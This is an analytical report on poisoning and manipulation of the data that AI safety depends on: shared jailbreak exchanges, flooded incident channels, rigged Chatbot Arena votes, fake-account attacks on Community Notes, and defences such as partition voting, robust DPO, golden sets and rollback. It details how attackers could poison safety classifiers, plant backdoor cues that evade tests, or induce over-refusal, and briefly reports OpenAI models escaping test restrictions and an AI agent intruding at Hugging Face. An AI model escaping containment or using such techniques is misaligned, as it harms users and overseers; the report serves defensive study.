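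In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A presidential task force is also considering how developers should report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force discussed the question on 12 November but adopted no rule. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that CISA's absence from public discussion of the task force could make it harder to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

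The table sets out what each organisation has made public.

| Exchange | Who may contribute | How it checks entries | Provenance | Withdrawal of false entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies; a trial with other developers is planned | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Exchange on model copying | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Not published | Not published | Not published |
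| CISA's playbook | Partners, and anyone else by email | CISA validates and analyses reports; method not published | Checklist asks for source and confidence; CISA anonymises reports | No procedure in the playbook |
| White House coordination group | AI developers and essential services; members not named | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided when officials last described it | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

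The companies may well have checks that they don't publish because they prefer not to tell attackers how they work. But without those details, outsiders can't judge how well these exchanges would handle a false entry.

Withdrawing a shared entry may be the hardest part. A company can delete a jailbreak from a shared repository in seconds, but this doesn't remove its effect on filters that other companies have already trained with it. To undo the damage, every recipient would need a record of what it had built from each entry.

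### False entries in a test set

Suppose a safety classifier blocks 80% of genuine jailbreaks, and a developer tests it on 1,000 shared prompts that are all labelled as jailbreaks. An attacker supplied 100 of them, so the poisoning rate is 10% of the test set. The attacker can push the result in either direction:

| What the 100 false entries are | Prompts blocked | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|
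| None; all 1,000 are genuine jailbreaks | 800 | 80% |
| Crude attacks that any filter blocks | 720 + 100 | 82% |
| Harmless questions, which the classifier correctly lets through | 720 + 0 | 72% |

The last row could cause lasting harm. A second classifier that caught as many real jailbreaks but also wrongly blocked those harmless questions would score 82%, ten points more than the better one. A developer trying to raise its score would therefore train its filter to produce false positives. AV-Test's contaminated set gave antivirus companies a similar incentive to flag worthless files.

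These numbers are invented, and no public evidence suggests that the Forum's test datasets contain false entries. But if six companies share a test set that contains false entries, they will all see the same misleading pattern, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A member could also do well on the prompts it contributed because it had already trained its filter on them.

### False reports that use up reviewers' time

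A false report can do damage even if nobody believes it, because someone has to spend time reading it. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, experienced this with their bug bounty, which let anyone with a HackerOne account report a security flaw for a possible reward. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports appeared to be worthless text written by AI, and that only about 5% of all reports had described real vulnerabilities.

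The project was receiving about two reports a week. Three or four volunteers looked at each one, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it, so a single report could take between 1.5 and 12 hours of their time. About one report in 20 identified a real flaw. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

The curl case is a real incident but not a deliberate attack, since most of the senders presumably wanted the money. Removing the reward takes away that motive but would not deter someone who wanted to keep reviewers busy. A ban on AI-written reports would also shut out some useful ones, because curl's developers have fixed many real bugs that a researcher found with AI tools, and AI systems have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities.

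Official channels for AI incidents could face the same problem. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI passed in 2025, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's, but the law doesn't prescribe a way to verify either. CISA's email address is also open to the public, but only for cybersecurity.

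Suppose such an office can investigate 50 public reports a month and normally receives 40 genuine ones. An attacker then sends 400 convincing fakes. If the staff can't tell them apart and choose at random, they will investigate 50 of 440 reports and reach only four or five of the genuine ones. Putting developers' reports first, as SB 53 does, lets the office keep handling those reports despite the fakes, but it disadvantages employees and users who report something a developer would prefer to hide.

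Developers could also hide a serious incident without lying, by reporting every trivial one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if reportable incidents are defined too broadly, officials could receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but curl's experience supports the warning. Narrow definitions, however, could let a developer leave out early warnings, which the Forum would prefer companies to share voluntarily.

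### Votes that move a public ranking

Outsiders who want to know which AI models are best often look at Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, using the same formula that reward models use for preferences.

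This anonymity is weak. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple program could recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers more than 95% of the time. An attacker could therefore start many comparisons and vote only when the chosen model appeared, always in its favour. The researchers simulated this attack on 1.7 million real votes and did not test it on the live site.

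| Move in the simulated ranking | False votes | Comparisons the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

With 129 models and two in each comparison, any given model appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the attacker has to start far more comparisons than it votes in. The site can look for users who do this.

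*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other 64 comparisons. Because scores depend on one another, an attacker can also gain by voting against whichever model ranks just above its own. In a simulation with six models ranked about 92nd on average, 20,000 such votes raised them by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only for its own model. The method still gained five or six places when the attacker's model never appeared. These results assume ideal conditions, in which the attacker knew the name of every model.

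Chatbot Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues in 2025 that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The researchers compared such measures by what they would cost an attacker:

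total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the recognition program.

Without any defences, only the last term matters, and it came to about $440. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need to prepare a new one for each comparison, at about $2.20 each. Moving from second place to first would then cost about $99,000 (45,000 prompts × $2.20). A company whose sales depend on its ranking might still find that price reasonable. A company promoting its own model might pay much less, because it could recognise the model's answers to any prompt by logging them or giving them a hidden mark.

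Huang, Nasr and colleagues could identify attackers who voted at random when their target model was not in the comparison, but not attackers who followed the published ranking in those cases. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose the second group, because their votes would repeat its errors, but it would also mislead everyone else.

Min and colleagues had similar results. When their attacker cast about 20% of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. The attacker's chosen model still rose six or seven places, and the rule would also discard honest votes whenever a weaker model gave a better answer.

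#### Honest votes and extra models

Some methods of manipulation involve no false votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested such methods in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 real votes from the site. In one method, people ask questions that suit a particular model and then vote honestly. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, and as few as 500 added prompts could change a model's position. Checking whether voters are honest or independent would not catch this method, because their votes are sincere.

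The effect can also spread to other tests. Fleisig and colleagues point out that developers may later reuse the site's prompts to evaluate new models, and a set with too many Hungarian questions would favour models that are good at Hungarian. A related bias can arise without an attacker. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 account of Chatbot Arena, warns that some models have become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular there.

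The other method, adding extra models, is open only to those who submit models. If model A usually beats model C, and A's closest rival beats C less often, adding copies of C helps A more than the rival. Adding ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. Combining extra models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places. Fleisig and colleagues proposed giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest gain from extra copies from 15 places to eight, but increased the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81.

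A large number of votes offers some protection. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in line with the total. In a ranking with 100,000 votes, gaining two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, or less than 2%. At the same rate, LMArena's main text ranking, with over 5 million votes, would require up to 100,000. This scaling differs from that of backdoors, probably because honest votes directly oppose false ones.

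Developers have already gained from Chatbot Arena's own rules, without anyone having to break into the site or cast a false vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Even identical models get slightly different scores by chance, so publishing only the highest overstates how good the model is. In the paper's simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The site disputes how much the practice mattered.

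Chatbot Arena measures what people like, not whether a model is safe, and OpenAI's misleading A/B results show how much the two can differ. A manipulated ranking would therefore mislead overseers only indirectly. For example, it might make a developer's model look too weak to need close testing, or make a permissive model look like the one the public wants.

### The case for sharing

The Forum's exchange lacks most of the features that these attacks exploit. A spammer could open millions of Hotmail accounts, but an attacker cannot add fake members to a group of six companies. Each member knows which company sent an entry and can ask for more details. The Forum has also built legal protections for confidential exchange. A member caught sending false data would presumably lose its partners' trust, and perhaps its place in the group.

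Refusing to share also has a price. Suppose each of six companies sees 30% of new jailbreaks, and what one sees is independent of what the others see. A company on its own knows about 30%. If all six pool their findings, they know about

1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%.

Real companies see some of the same attacks, so they would gain less from sharing, but a single example can be valuable. In Peng and colleagues' experiments on Rapid Response, training on one example of each kind of jailbreak stopped almost all further attacks of that kind. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, though it gives no figures.

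Fear of legal trouble can also keep honest information out. The US law protecting companies that share cyber threat information is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reported that a new federal council for critical infrastructure lacks its predecessor's liability protections. If cautious companies stop contributing, any false entries will make up a larger share of what remains.

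### What a bad or careless member could still do

Closed membership controls who submits entries, but the entries can still originate with outsiders, because members collect jailbreaks from bounty programmes, public forums and their own users. If an outsider got a crafted jailbreak past one company's checks, it could reach the other five through the exchange as an entry from a trusted member. Something similar happened in the antivirus industry, where companies that knew one another well passed on files a stranger had uploaded.

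An attacker might also break into a member's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions during an internal test and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets and models. Hugging Face separately reported that an intruding AI agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials. EconoTimes's report on both disclosures mentioned no altered data. But an intruder who can read a collection of jailbreaks may be able to add to it, and other members would have little reason to doubt an entry from a fellow member's account.

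A self-interested member could exploit the sharing without breaking any of the Forum's published rules. It could share the jailbreaks that work best on its rivals and delay sharing those that embarrass it. It could also send borderline prompts labelled as dangerous, knowing that companies that trained on them would refuse more legitimate customers. Former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of doing much the same to its competitors, but the company denied it. In the exchange on model copying, a company might be tempted to name a rival's customers as suspects on weak evidence. Nobody has publicly accused a Forum member of doing any of these things.

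Such behaviour would be hard to prove, because an honest company can also send a doubtful entry. Selective silence would be even harder to detect, since the other members can't see what a company has kept back. They might notice only if a researcher reported the same flaw to several members, or if an attack that one company had quietly fixed later appeared elsewhere.

The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced AI. Each new company would see attacks that the current six members miss. But it would also bring its own bounty hunters, contractors and users, so the existing members would have to rely on checks they don't control.

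## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A developer can limit what each contributor supplies, combine contributions so that false ones have less influence, or detect a poisoned model around the time of its release. All of these defences can also exclude honest data. The first true report of a new attack looks unlike anything the developer has seen, so a filter for unusual contributions will tend to reject it, leaving users unprotected until more reports arrive.

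### Limits on each contributor

Suppose 100,000 honest users give one rating each, while 50 attackers give 1,000 each. The attackers supply 50,000 of the 150,000 ratings, or a third. If the developer counts at most five ratings per account, the attackers' share falls to 250 of 100,250, or about 0.25%. But if the attackers open 5,000 fake accounts, they can submit 25,000 ratings without breaking the limit, which raises their share to 20%.

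Bursztein recommends either a cap of this kind or weights that shrink as a contributor sends more. If a user's second rating counted for half, the third for a third and so on, one user's 1,000 ratings would count as about 7.5, and the original 50 attackers would hold 0.37% of the total weight. He also says that companies widely limit how often one account or network address can act, which has fed a black market in accounts and addresses.

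Caps on contributions per person work better for ratings than for jailbreak reports. A skilled researcher may find dozens of jailbreaks, and a cap of five would discard most of them. Capping the number of training examples per person has a similar drawback. In Peng and colleagues' main test of Rapid Response, a single report of each new jailbreak strategy produced 1,000 training examples. A limit of 100 per contributor would remove 90% of them when the developer had no other source.

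### Why fake accounts are hard to stop

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a computer network with no central operator can't reliably distinguish many participants from one participant using many names. If the network makes every newcomer solve a computational puzzle, an attacker whose computer is 100 times as powerful as the weakest one the network accepts can solve 100 puzzles and pass as 100 participants. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the same computer can keep taking the test under new names. If a newcomer instead needs three members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can admit as many fakes as they like.

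Douceur concluded that only a trusted authority that certifies identities can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. Researchers have found no easy alternative. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 papers, about half of which suggest certification or state the problem without solving it.

An AI company can be that authority for its own users, but it has to decide how much proof to demand. Community Notes, the system X's users run to add context to misleading posts, requires a phone number from a trusted carrier. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimate that this costs an attacker about $3 per account per month. At that price, the 5,000 fake accounts in the example would cost $15,000 a month, enough to deter a prankster but not a well-funded group. Stricter checks would raise the price, but they would also exclude some honest people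 and wouldn't catch stolen accounts, which spammers have used to vote on their own mail.

Fake accounts also undermine the safeguard of waiting for several people to report the same thing. Suppose honest users report a new jailbreak once every two days on average. A developer that requires five reports before acting will wait about ten days instead of two. An attacker with five accounts can send five matching reports in an afternoon, so the rule delays the response to true reports more than to false ones.

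### Reputation and provenance

Instead of treating all accounts alike, a developer can give more weight to people who have been reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models that estimate a reliability value, β, for each person. In the usual version, the reward-model formula becomes

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is again the difference between the two answers' scores. If d is 2, a person with β = 1 should choose the better answer 88% of the time, one with β = 0.25 only 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 half the time. The model therefore learns little from people whose choices look random.

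The survey points out that a single value per person is the same in every context. An attacker could earn a high value by rating recipes honestly and then use it to lie about one sensitive subject. A specialist who is the first to recognise a new danger has the opposite problem, because disagreeing with everyone else looks like unreliability. (Both are inferences from the formula.)

Choosing which annotators to trust can also change the labels when nobody is attacking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators' backgrounds, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these people out in advance. The paper leaves open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward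 model.

A developer can judge a contribution by its source, as Microsoft did when it asked antivirus companies where their shared files came from. Refusing everything of unknown origin would shut out anonymous researchers. A compromise would be to respond narrowly to an unverified report, for instance by blocking only close copies of the reported prompt, and to train on variants of the prompt after someone has checked the report. This would limit the damage from a crafted report, but other jailbreaks of the same kind would work in the meantime. Nobody appears to have measured that trade-off for AI safeguards.

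Bursztein warns that attackers may try to exploit penalties for false feedback. Some have used fake likes to promote innocent people's content in the hope that Google would penalise those people, so the person who benefits from false feedback isn't necessarily the one who sent it.

### Averages that resist false ratings

The method used to combine ratings can provide some protection. Suppose nine honest people rate an answer 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, and attackers then add ratings of 1. The table compares the ordinary mean, the median (the middle rating) and a trimmed mean that ignores the two highest and two lowest ratings.

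| Ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest ratings | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| With two false ratings of 1 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8 |
| With four false ratings of 1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 7 |
| With ten false ratings of 1 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 1 |

The trimmed mean works well until there are more false ratings than it removes from the bottom. The median tolerates more false ratings but fails once the attackers are in the majority, so neither method helps against an attacker with enough fake accounts.

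Now suppose the ratings measure how dangerous an answer is. Eight people see nothing wrong and give it a 1, while a biologist recognises a new hazard and gives it a 10. The mean is 2, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 1, so the only correct rating has no effect. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether the 10 came from a biologist or an attacker.

A developer can reduce this drawback by treating an outlier as a reason to investigate. Google's cloud service did something similar in 2017, when people began abusing it to mine cryptocurrency. Bursztein reports that the company hadn't anticipated the scale of the abuse, but its anomaly detection picked up the sudden change in how the affected machines behaved. For safety ratings, the median could set the training label while a person reviewed any extreme score. But an attacker could then send extreme scores to waste reviewers'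 time, as worthless reports did at curl.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of, say, 100 groups, based only on the example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the 100 models vote on every new input. Adding an example changes only one group, so it can change only one model's vote.

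Suppose 80 models classify a request as unsafe and 20 as safe. At worst, one poisoned contribution moves one vote from the larger side to the smaller, which reduces the lead by two. After 29 such contributions, the vote is 51 to 49 and the answer is still "unsafe". A thirtieth could produce a tie. The number that cannot change the answer, whichever way ties go, is therefore

(80 − 20 − 1) / 2, rounded down, or 29.

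Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another.

The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes the poison, but it also limits the influence of honest data. If 80 of the 100 models mistake a new jailbreak for a safe request, 29 true reports can't change the majority vote. Rapid Response, by contrast, can block a new kind of jailbreak after one report. A developer could match that speed by giving every model variants of each new report, but then one crafted report could influence all 100 votes.

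The method also reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on three collections of small images. On traffic signs, the vote was 89% accurate with 50 models but 56% with 100. The table shows the results for handwritten digits and general photographs.

| Images | Models | Average training examples per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes to the training data that half the test answers could withstand |
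|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 45% | None |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so the method worked well on them. With photographs, adding models weakened the protection because each model had too little data to be accurate. Going from 50 to 1,000 models also increased the total training time on one processor from about 75 minutes to 300.

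Results were much better when the attacker could change only the labels. Each model could then learn general features from all the photographs and use its own group only for the labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89%, and half the test answers could withstand 392 false labels. This approach would suit a developer that writes its own prompts and answers and asks outsiders only to judge them, but users who rate a chatbot also write some of the messages in the conversation.

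Splitting and voting may leave little room for a fundamentally better guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, this defence comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied the idea to language models. The researchers divided 50,000 examples of how to use software tools among 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, and had the copies vote on what to write. For a typical test request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training data, to make the system call a wrong tool chosen by the attacker. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training.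 But on one processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require much more hardware.

Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 models on separate parts of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, after poisoning 10% of it with an attack from *PoisonBench*. The attack's success rate was as high as 48.9% against single models but below 6% against the vote in every case. The guarantee can't explain this result, because with 20 models it covers at most nine poisoned examples. This attacker supplied thousands, so some must have reached every model. Each model trained on only about a twentieth of the data, which may have included too little poison to learn from, or may have left the model learning less of everything. Ghitu and Wicker still list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

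### Preference training for false ratings

Training many copies of a model is expensive, so other researchers have tried to make a single training run more resistant. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a way to do this for DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. In the simple models that the paper analyses, a list of numbers represents each answer. Reversing a label changes the training by an amount proportional to

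s = β × (distance between the two answers' lists),

where β is a constant. A developer can calculate s for every pair without knowing which labels are false. If it believes that at most K labels are false, it removes the K pairs with the highest s, or gives them less weight.

The researchers tested this on 160,000 pairs after reversing 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained model departed from one trained on clean labels (0 means no difference). When the attacker had reversed the pairs with the highest s, removing those pairs cut the departure from 0.155 to 0.018. Removing pairs helped much less against an attacker who chose them to push the model towards a particular goal, reducing the departure only from 0.130 to 0.118. All the models in that second test had an extra penalty for moving away from their starting point.

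This defence discarded 48,000 pairs, most of which were honestly labelled in the second test. It removes the pairs whose answers differ most, and those might include a clear refusal paired with a detailed harmful answer, the kind of example that teaches a model to refuse. This is an inference, since the tests didn't measure refusals. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer discards good data unnecessarily. When the attacks were smaller, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The main tests also used a model far simpler than a chatbot.

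*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead keeps all the pairs and penalises the model for being overconfident about uncertain preferences. This method did better than ordinary DPO on noisy ratings, and the paper notes that earlier robust methods can be too conservative. But resisting noise is easier than resisting an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify, as Fu and colleagues found with another variant of DPO.

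#### Raters who exaggerate

Some dishonest raters only want the model to suit their own tastes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. Its simplest example involves two people and two answers. Say Anna cares only about humour and Ben only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on accuracy.

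| | Anna's score for A | Ben's score for A | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Anna pretends to dislike accuracy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Anna gets the answer she prefers by pretending to dislike accuracy, and Ben gets nothing he values. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one person who does this can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad, no matter how many raters there are.

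Removing every incentive to lie can also greatly reduce raters' total satisfaction. In the worst case, any method that does so delivers only 1/k of the best achievable total, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which says that a voting rule nobody can gain from manipulating must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can leave almost everyone unhappy.

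Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each quality, such as humour or accuracy. Under certain assumptions, raters then gain little by lying. The method's error has one part that shrinks as the number of raters grows and another proportional to

k × √(d / n),

where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of ratings per person. With 100 raters, halving the second part takes four times as many ratings from each of them. That might be practical for a team of paid annotators, but most chatbot users rate very few answers. The work is purely theoretical, and a person with enough fake accounts could still control the median.

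### Requiring agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes tries to make a large group of like-minded raters count for less. Users propose notes on misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, which usually corresponds to political leaning. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X normally publishes a note only if i_n exceeds 0.40.

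Suppose 90 raters at position −0.5 call a note helpful and 10 raters at +0.5 call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9. Leaving aside μ and the raters' generosity, the algorithm draws a straight line through the two groups' ratings and reads off its height at the midpoint of the scale, which is 0.5. The 90 votes therefore count for no more than the 10. (The real algorithm also includes penalties that keep all the values small.)

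This stops a crowd from one side, but not an attacker with accounts on both. Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts whose rating histories made them look politically diverse, and had them support the same note. Using X's public data up to January 2025, they found that fewer than ten such ratings per note could push 7% to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Attacking a single note would cost about $30, almost all of it for the accounts. They also found that an extra "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score, because it tilts the line.

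The experiment tested only the core algorithm, not the live site, where X also looks for accounts that vote together and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. In response to the study, X began comparing each note's overall score with its score among people the site had asked to rate it, and it holds back notes when the two differ greatly. If the site asked a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. That figure comes from the study's own cost model, and four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X's owner.

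Attackers can also suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). A filter removed raters who often disagreed with the final verdicts, and it worked well while few raters were dishonest. When about 12% of raters always voted against helpful notes, they shifted the verdicts so much that the filter no longer caught them, and no helpful notes were published.

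Even with only honest raters, the algorithm held back more than 40% of the helpful notes in this larger simulation. When every simulated rater rated every note, it held back only 1.3%, so much of the loss probably came from having too few ratings. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that the real site published only 8.3% of notes, after an average delay of 26 hours. If a jailbreak report had to wait that long for agreement, users would be exposed for more than a day.

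A scoring method that learns which raters are reliable may help. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes one. The researchers tested it on real data from 172,780 active raters, replacing the votes of 1,000 people with partisan, random or uniformly positive ones. The method gave those people an average weight of 0.475, compared with 1.001 for honest raters. However, these attackers didn't coordinate, and a more patient group could vote honestly until it wanted to manipulate a particular result.

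It is unclear which groups would have to agree about an AI safeguard. Agreement between conservatives and liberals might be useful for judging answers about elections, but neither group is especially able to recognise dangerous chemistry. Requiring specialists and ordinary users to agree could let ordinary users veto warnings they don't understand.

### Checks before release

Besides limiting each contributor's share, Bursztein recommends two checks, because false data will sometimes get through. Developers should compare each new classifier with the previous one, and release it only if it performs accurately on a golden set of known attacks and normal content.

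The comparison can use old traffic, a live A/B test or a "dark launch", in which the new classifier processes real traffic but its decisions have no effect. The developer needs to look at each subject separately. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 1% of a million requests, 1,000 of which are harmless legal questions. If poisoning makes it block 980 of those questions, the overall rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, but the rate for legal questions rises from almost zero to 98%.

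But a genuine fix also changes the results. A classifier newly trained to recognise a jailbreak should block requests that the previous version allowed, so someone must decide whether each large change is an improvement. This review takes time when the developer is trying to close a gap quickly.

A golden set catches general damage, but like any other test it misses a backdoor whose cue it doesn't contain, because the model behaves normally without the cue. Suppose the cue is a random sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows a trillion possible cues. A golden set of 10,000 prompts with 100 words each contains about a million three-word sequences, so its chance of including the cue is about one in a million. Making the set ten times larger would raise that chance only to one in 100,000. Even if the cue did appear in one prompt, the model would fail only one of the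 10,000 tests, and the developer might dismiss the failure as an ordinary mistake.

A closed set also goes out of date. Adding newly reported attacks keeps it useful, but gives outsiders a way to influence it. Staff can keep contributors' text out by writing their own versions of reported attacks, but this takes more work.

### Staged release, rollback and removal

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. If the developer starts with 10%, a poisoned update can harm only those users before anyone has a chance to notice. But if the update fixes a real jailbreak, attackers can keep using that jailbreak against the old version, which still serves the other 90%. An attacker with a backdoor can also wait for the full release before using its cue.

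Bursztein advises companies to prepare for failures by deciding whom to call and making sure they can delay or stop a classifier while they investigate. Rolling back to an earlier version is usually faster than repairing the new one, though it took OpenAI about a day with GPT-4o. A rollback also undoes every legitimate improvement made since that version, and the developer must know when the poison arrived to choose a clean version. A product that updates every five hours goes through 48 versions in ten days, and if the poison entered at the start of that period, all 48 may be affected.

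The dependable way to remove a contributor's influence is to retrain without their data, which can be expensive for a large model. Levine and Feizi's method could make this cheaper, because each example affects only one of the models. But if 50 attackers each had five ratings scattered at random among 100 models, about 92 of the models would need retraining. Assigning data by account instead of by example would reduce that to about 40. (These figures follow from the design and don't come from an experiment.)

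Removal also depends on records of which training examples came from each person, which a company may not have if it detaches ratings from users' identities. Replacing each user's name with a random label would keep each person's ratings together without revealing who they are, although the conversations might still identify some people.

### Matching defences to channels

The table shows where each defence is most useful and whether anyone has tested it. "Tested elsewhere" covers spam filters, image classifiers, fact-checking and simple statistical models.

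| Defence | Channels it suits | Evidence against poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per contributor | Ratings, datasets | Only proposed | Ignores much of what prolific honest contributors send |
| Stricter identity checks | Ratings, reported jailbreaks | Only proposed, with estimates of the cost to attackers | Less privacy, fewer honest contributors |
| Weighting or filtering by a user's record | Ratings, reported jailbreaks | Tested on language models: good against crude trolls, harmful against subtle ones | Penalises newcomers and lone experts |
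| Provenance | Reported jailbreaks, datasets, exchanges | Only proposed; Microsoft adopted it for antivirus files but published no results | Excludes anonymous reports |
| Testing each contribution's effect before training | Datasets, exchanges | Tested elsewhere: strong against broad attacks, weak against targeted ones | Much slower training, may reject new attacks |
| Screening reports and using a model that resists injected instructions | Reported jailbreaks | Tested on language models | Some lost reports, possibly worse training examples |
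| Median of raters' preferences | Ratings from regular annotators | Only proposed, with mathematical proofs | Ignores a correct minority |
| Splitting the data and voting | Ratings, datasets | Tested on small language models | Many models to run, slow to learn from rare reports |
| Removing high-impact preference pairs | Ratings, datasets | Tested elsewhere | Discards honest data |
| Agreement between opposed groups | Ratings | Tested elsewhere | Delay, many good contributions lost |
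| Comparison with the previous version | All four | Only proposed | Staff must judge each large change |
| Golden set | All four | Only proposed; similar tests missed backdoors in language models | Needs constant updating |
| Staged release and rollback | All four | Only proposed; OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o fixed a fault that no attacker had caused | Delays or undoes genuine fixes |
| Retraining without a contributor's data | All four | Only proposed | Computing time, detailed records |
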